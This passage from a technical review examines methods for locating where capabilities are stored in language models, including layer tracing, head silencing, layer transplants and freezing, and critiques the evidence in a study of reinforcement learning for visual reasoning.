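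Some researchers now combine tests for this reason. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) distinguishes parts that are causally involved in recognising a person from parts where the information can be edited. It chooses layers using tracing, weight transplants and a check for interference, and reports that these layers were important for removing one identity while keeping others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some capabilities depend on particular attention heads and that silencing those heads can remove a capability selectively. A selective loss is better evidence of where a capability is stored than a general collapse, since a broken output scale would damage every capability.

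Combining tests helps only if their results agree. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) applied several tests to models that answer questions about images. When they skipped layers, the late ones mattered most for reasoning. Transplanting the middle and late layers from models trained by reinforcement learning raised reasoning scores by 3, 1 and 4 points in three model families. They conclude that changes in these layers are transferable and necessary.

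The evidence for "necessary" is weak. The reinforcement learning was repeated with one third of the layers frozen at a time. Normal training had raised the reasoning score from 26 to 34. The score still reached 34 with the late layers frozen, 38 with the middle layers frozen and 36 with the early layers frozen. On a second measure, which tests whether a model reasons equally well from an image and from a description of it, normal training raised the score from 21 to 29. With the late layers frozen, it still rose to 27. Most of the improvement could evidently come from changes to other layers.

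The transplants were also less consistent than the conclusion implies. In one family, transplanting only the early layers raised the reasoning score by 19 points, far more than the middle and late layers did.

Claims about where competence is stored are better supported when a network's design confines new learning to known components. *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes a language model and adds small new pathways alongside its attention and feed-forward components. Reinforcement learning changes only the pathways, so everything it adds must be in them. In several settings, the gains were competitive with those from ordinary reinforcement learning. The pathways could also be moved into another model with a matching structure, and in two of three such models, further training after the move brought additional gains.

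Even then, the pathways hold only what reinforcement learning added. They work on signals from the frozen model, which supplies the language and most of the knowledge the task requires. A lesion in the frozen model could do more harm than removing every pathway, even though none of the new learning is stored there.
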